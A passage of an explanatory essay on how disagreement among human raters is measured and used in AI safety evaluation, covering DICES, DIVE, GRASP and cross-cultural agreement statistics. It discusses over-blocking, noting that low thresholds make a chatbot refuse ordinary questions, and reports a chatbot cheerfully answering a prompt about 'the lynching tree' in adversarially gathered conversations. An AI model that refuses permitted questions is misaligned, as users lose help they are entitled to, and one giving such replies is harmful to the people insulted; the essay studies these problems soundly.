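$$\text{normalized } \kappa_x = \frac{\kappa_x}{\sqrt{\kappa_X \, \kappa_Y}}$$

Here $\kappa_X$ and $\kappa_Y$ are the ordinary κ within each group. A value near 1 means that the second group largely reproduced the first group's results, no matter how much people disagreed within each group.

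They tried it on four million judgements of facial expressions in videos, from raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur.

| Emotion | Cities | κ within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.45, 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
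| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Raters in Mexico City and Budapest saw awe in roughly the same videos, even though the labels for awe fall far short of the usual standard for agreement among raters. The labels for contentment from Kuala Lumpur meet that standard because raters there agreed with each other, but they didn't agree at all with raters in Mexico City. A company that tested its product only in Kuala Lumpur would not have discovered this disagreement.

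The normalized score is less dependable when agreement within the cities is close to zero, because it then divides one small, uncertain number by another. Wong and colleagues leave confidence intervals to future work. The score also can't explain why agreement differs between cities. Wong and colleagues attribute the differences to the raters, because the videos, platform and labelling form were the same in each city, but the differences between raters may not be cultural. Kuala Lumpur had the highest internal agreement on all five emotions that the paper discusses in detail. For contemplation it reached 0.75, against 0.05 in Mexico City and 0.12 in Budapest. Wong and colleagues warn that unusually high agreement in a crowd can be a sign of collusion.

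### Carelessness and bad instructions

Aroyo accepts that some disagreement is noise. Two of the three causes of disagreement she lists are unclear tasks and workers who don't do the job properly. CrowdTruth is meant to separate the causes after the votes are collected.

Kraus and Kroll suggest deciding earlier how to treat disagreement, based on the task. If raters count how often a name appears in a document, there is one right answer, so disagreement is an error. If they classify images, some reasonable disagreement will remain even with good guidelines. If they judge whether a remark is sexist, they have to draw on their own beliefs, so researchers should expect disagreement and keep it. Kraus and Kroll still expect some noise in every task and recommend practice rounds, short sessions and a small pilot study to reduce it.

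They tested this while choosing between two filters for a company's chatbot. They recruited 86 people to judge whether questions called for a subjective or value-based answer, and removed six who failed an attention check. The remaining 80 still agreed very little, scoring 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure related to κ.

The rest of the disagreement isn't necessarily signal, though. The two filters had disagreed on all 50 questions, so these were probably harder than most. Raters also had to apply two definitions at once and could answer "maybe", so some of them may have been confused about the task. Kraus and Kroll eventually averaged the answers to each question and chose the stricter filter for everyone. A filter has to either block a question or let it through, so somebody has to settle the disagreement.

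The contentment ratings are better evidence against the noise objection. Careless raters would disagree with their neighbours as much as with people in another country, but raters in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur agreed with others in their own city and not with those in the other. Different understandings of the word "contentment" could explain this pattern.

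## 2023 to 2026: who judges whether an AI's answer is safe

Aroyo opened NeurIPS in December 2023 with "The Many Faces of Responsible AI". ChatGPT was a year old, and companies were paying people to judge whether chatbots' replies were safe. She argued that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, depends on data as much as on algorithms. Because generative AI reaches many cultures at once, she wanted developers to stop looking for "a single point of truth" and build a range of perspectives into their data. She conceded in her abstract that sorting examples into positive and negative "has served us well so far".

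### The lynching tree

Much of her evidence came from DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations that many people had rated for safety. In one, a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports how 104 people in the United States judged that reply.

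| Raters | Share who called it unsafe |
|---|---|
| All 104 | 59% |
| Black (23) | 70% |
| White (25) | 36% |
| Gen X and older (27) | 67% |
| Gen Z (49) | 55% |
| Women (57) | 61% |
| Men (47) | 55% |

By majority vote, the White raters alone would have passed the reply and the Black raters alone would have failed it. Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racist violence have made Black Americans more sensitive to the subject.

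The gap between Black and White raters is about 16 people out of 23 against 9 out of 25. A gap that large happens by chance about one time in fifty, so you would expect about seven among the 350 conversations these people rated, even if race made no difference. This one is probably real because it has such an obvious explanation. The gap between women and men is small enough to be chance.

### What DICES recorded

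In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues describe two sets of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Raters judged the chatbot's last reply in each conversation.

| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters | 173, in India and the US | 123, all in the US |
| Raters per conversation | 60 to 70 | 123 |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |
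| Low-quality raters removed | 13 | 19 |

For the larger set, the researchers balanced the raters by country and gender. For the smaller one, they aimed for equal numbers in twelve groups defined by age and by race or ethnicity. They then removed 19 people, including some who had rushed or given every conversation the same label. That left the 104 who judged the lynching-tree reply.

The definition of "unsafe" is broad, and the questions cover misinformation, political opinions and endorsements of brands or celebrities as well as violence and hatred. If a rater answers "yes" to any question, the whole conversation counts as unsafe for that rater.

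This rule magnifies small mistakes. A rater with an independent 2% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each of 16 questions would call 28% of harmless conversations unsafe. Some of the disagreement in DICES could therefore come from mistakes that would hardly matter on a single question.

### The experts were stricter

Each conversation in the smaller set also has a gold label, which one trust and safety expert chose and five others checked. The crowd's majority differed from the gold label on 34% of conversations. In 30% of all the conversations, the expert said unsafe and the crowd's majority said safe, and in 4% it was the reverse.

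That is about 105 conversations compared with 14. A company that replaced its experts with the majority vote of this diverse crowd would have let through far more conversations that the experts wanted to stop. Aroyo's argument doesn't depend on the majority being right, since she wants developers to look at the whole spread of votes. But the result is evidence against the idea that experts mainly miss harms that ordinary people notice.

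In the keynote, she separated the conversations with near-even votes from the rest.

| Crowd's vote | Conversations | Crowd majority differed from the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Near-even | about 70 | 50%, or about 35 |
| Clearer majority | about 280 | 30%, or about 84 |

The first row is what you'd expect when a few votes decide the majority, since a coin toss would also differ from the expert half the time. The second row is more surprising, because roughly 70% of the disagreements with the experts occurred where the crowd had a clearer majority. The experts may have applied company policies that the crowd didn't know or didn't share, and adding more raters wouldn't settle that kind of disagreement.

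### Do near-even votes disappear?

According to AIhub, votes were nearly even on about 20% of the 350 conversations when all 123 raters were counted. The share was between 35% and 23% with 20 to 50 raters, and around 40% or more with fewer than 20. Aroyo used this to argue that the usual three to five raters are too few.

Chance explains much of the pattern. If 70% of people think a conversation is safe, five raters will still split three to two about 44% of the time. The table shows how often a vote would be near-even, with each side getting between 37.5% and 62.5% of the votes, for such a conversation and for one that divides people in half. The last column is for an imaginary dataset in which 20% of conversations divide people in half and the other 80% divide them 70 to 30.

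| Raters | People split 70–30 | People split 50–50 | Imaginary dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 63% | 48% |
| 10 | 34% | 66% | 40% |
| 40 | 19% | 92% | 34% |
| 123 | 3% | 99% | 22% |

The imaginary dataset gives figures close to Aroyo's, even though nobody in it changes their opinion as raters are added. Her finding therefore mostly shows how unreliable small panels are. They make fairly clear conversations look controversial and can also hide real disagreement, as with the guitar photographs.

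The 20% that remained with 123 raters is the more useful number, because a panel that large rarely splits almost evenly by chance. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, an earlier study of the 990 conversations by Aroyo, Díaz and colleagues, found a similar figure. With 40 ratings per conversation, about a quarter of the conversations had between 15 and 25 votes on each side.

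They also repeated the study four months later with 19 of the same raters. Eleven of the 19 contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Differences in background between raters can't explain why someone disagrees with themselves. Aroyo and colleagues write that they still need better ways to tell good disagreement from bad.

### Which groups differ

When each person rates hundreds of conversations, one very strict rater could make a whole group look strict on average. To account for this, Homan and colleagues used a multilevel model, which estimates how strict each rater is and how unsafe each conversation is, along with the effects of race, gender, age and education. They applied it to 252 raters and all 1,340 conversations.

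Race alone had no clear effect on whether raters called a conversation unsafe. Gender alone probably did, with an 89% chance that the difference existed but only a 38% chance that it was large. Combining the two gave clearer results. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely.

Homan and colleagues are most confident about the effect of age, but they contradict themselves about its direction. They write in their results that each step up in age group goes with 35% fewer "safe" ratings, but in their discussion that younger raters are more likely to say "unsafe". These claims can't both be true in general, so the age effect is hard to use until someone resolves the contradiction.

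Some of their most striking estimates depend on very few people. Indigenous raters without a college education were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to report a conversation as unsafe, but there were only ten Indigenous raters, and the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71.

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, a paper Aroyo co-wrote, ask whether the members of a group agree with each other more than they agree with outsiders. They divide one kind of agreement by the other to get a group association index:

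$$\text{GAI} = \frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement between the group and everyone else}}$$

The index divides an ordinary measure of inter-rater agreement by the cross-group measure Aroyo had helped develop for facial expressions. An index of 1 means the group makes no difference. To test whether an index could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the demographic profiles among raters many times and counted how often the shuffled groups gave a result as extreme as the real one.

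These are some of the results for the 350 conversations.

| Group | Raters | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | GAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

All five are significant by the usual test, but only the index for White men remains significant after correction for the number of tests. White men agreed with each other largely because they chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe". The group had nine men, so this is weak evidence about White men in general.

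Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that researchers rating chatbots for safety should prioritize diversity of race and gender, and that age may matter less. This seems to conflict with the strong age effect in Homan and colleagues' model, though GRASP measures whether a group's members agree with each other, while the model measures how strictly the group rates.

They got different results from a larger dataset about offensive comments on social media, where age and region both mattered. Google Research's *Building AI for the pluralistic society* describes the dataset as covering more than 4,000 raters from 21 countries. Raters over 50 from China and its cultural neighbours had a GAI of 2.2, one of the highest in the study, but their agreement with each other was only 0.137. Their GAI was high because they agreed even less with everyone else, at 0.061. A high GAI therefore doesn't mean that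 a group shares an opinion that any one member could report.

### From conversations to images

Aroyo's later work is called pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems reflect differing human values instead of one averaged view. Her biography for a 2025 talk presents both CrowdTruth and GRASP as ways to achieve this. Her argument has changed less than the name for it, since CrowdTruth is a decade older than the talk.

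The main new evidence is DIVE, a dataset that Rastogi, Teh and colleagues built with Aroyo and described in *Whose View of Safety?* (2025). It contains 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts from the Adversarial Nibbler contest. The researchers recruited 23 to 25 people from each of 30 groups, such as Black Gen Z women or Latino Gen X men, and kept 637 people after excluding careless raters. Each person rated about 50 images on a five-point scale, first for how harmful they found the image and then for how harmful they thought others would find it.

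The table gives the chance that a rater from the first group scores an image as more harmful than a rater from the second. A value of 0.5 means no difference.

| Comparison | Harmful to me | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters against White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Women against men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Gen Z against Gen X | 0.503 | 0.502 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, but with almost 32,000 responses even a trivial difference can be. The age difference is too small to matter in practice. The gaps narrow when raters estimate how others would react, so they seem to know something about views they don't share.

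Small average differences can still change some decisions. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, and looked for images that the first panel would usually flag and the second would usually pass. Of the 450 images that might show bias, they found 24 to 28 such images for each of three groups: South Asian, Latino and Black raters. That is about 6%, which is a lot for people insulted by those images, but the two panels usually reached the same verdict.

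The comparison with trained policy raters is less convincing. Rastogi and colleagues report that these raters missed many of the biased images that the diverse crowd considered harmful, but they had chosen the images partly for disagreement. Each image had six votes, one from the contestant who had submitted it and five from policy raters, and the researchers first picked images with three votes on each side. Since the contestant had always voted "unsafe", the policy raters had voted three to two for "safe" on these images. When images had tied scores, the researchers preferred those that most policy raters had voted "safe", against the contestant. They therefore selected many images that policy raters had passed and somebody else had found harmful, which makes the policy raters look worse than they would on ordinary images.

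In DICES, the experts were stricter than the crowd, but in DIVE the crowd found harms in material that the experts had judged safe. The material in the two datasets was chosen so differently that a company can't infer from either result which group would be stricter about its own product.

### One reply for everyone

As Kraus and Kroll found with their filter, a company has to either send a chatbot's reply or withhold it, so it must turn a 59 to 41 vote into a single decision.

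A company that keeps all the raters' votes has more choice about which replies to block. A majority vote blocks a reply when more than half the raters call it unsafe, but there is no reason to use that threshold for every harm. A company might block a possible incitement to violence if 20% of raters object, and a mild political opinion only if 70% do. It could also look at each group separately and block a reply that most members of any one group consider unsafe. That rule would block the lynching-tree reply even if White raters made up most of the panel.

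Low thresholds can block too much. In the smaller DICES set, 33% of ratings were "unsafe", so a company that blocked any conversation with at least 30% "unsafe" ratings would block an average one from that set. Those conversations were deliberately provocative, but people do ask chatbots about race, politics and medicine, and a chatbot that refuses to answer can fail them too.

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, give a reason to preserve the votes anyway. They argue that standard practices produce an "engineered homogenization" that harms both knowledge and people, particularly marginalised groups, and propose a framework for deciding how to handle disagreement at each stage of development. A company that keeps the votes still has to overrule somebody, but it can see whom and explain why, which it can't do if it averages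 the votes before anyone looks at them.

The problem is worse in training than in filtering. Fine-tuning on many people's feedback still produces one model with one set of behaviors. Researchers can model raters individually, which helps recover minority views that a majority vote would lose, but they still have to decide how the fine-tuned model should use those views.

A company could adapt the model to each user instead of using a single answer. Rastogi and colleagues tried a simple version of this with one of Google's small, openly available Gemma models. They told it to rate images as a member of a particular group would, and compared its scores with that group's. The correlation was 0.23, up from 0.02 when they didn't mention a group. That is still weak, and the model was far smaller than the best ones. The correlation also rose by about the same amount for every group, so the model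 may have done better simply because it was told to answer as a person, whatever the group. To rule that out, they would need to check, for example, whether its scores when told to rate as a Black woman matched Black women's ratings better than other people's.

### How much a group tells you about a person

Adapting a model to someone's group also assumes that the group is a good guide to that person's views. Aroyo and colleagues don't claim this in their DICES paper, where they use demographics as stand-ins for social experiences that are hard to measure directly.

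Demographics are only a rough guide to how a person will rate an answer. A probability of 0.57 means that if you guessed that a Black rater would find an image more harmful than a White rater would, you'd be right only slightly more often than with a coin toss. In the GRASP results, Asian women agreed with people outside their group more than with each other. In Homan and colleagues' model, race, gender, age, education and the round of data collection together account for less than a third of the variation in ratings. The round made the largest difference, partly because the conversations changed, so demographics alone must account for even less.

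Other traits, such as moral values, may be more informative. In cross-cultural research on offensive language, people's moral values shaped what they found offensive far more than where they lived did. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that future studies test whether individual values also predict safety ratings. Values are harder to recruit for, because a company would have to question people before selecting them as raters.

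Demographic groups can still reasonably be used to check who is missing from a panel. A panel of White raters would have passed the lynching-tree reply, and recruiting Black raters would have revealed the problem even though they didn't all agree about it. This use only requires some views to be more common in one group than another. Predicting what a particular Black user wants from a chatbot requires much more, and the evidence from DICES and DIVE doesn't support such predictions.

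Aroyo gave a counterexample in the keynote, in which outsiders usually knew more than locals about a country's restaurant food. What restaurants serve is a matter of fact, and someone can live in a country for years without learning it. A developer who wants facts about a place should therefore test what raters know before assuming that locals know best. But an outsider can't know better than the people themselves whether a reply insults them.
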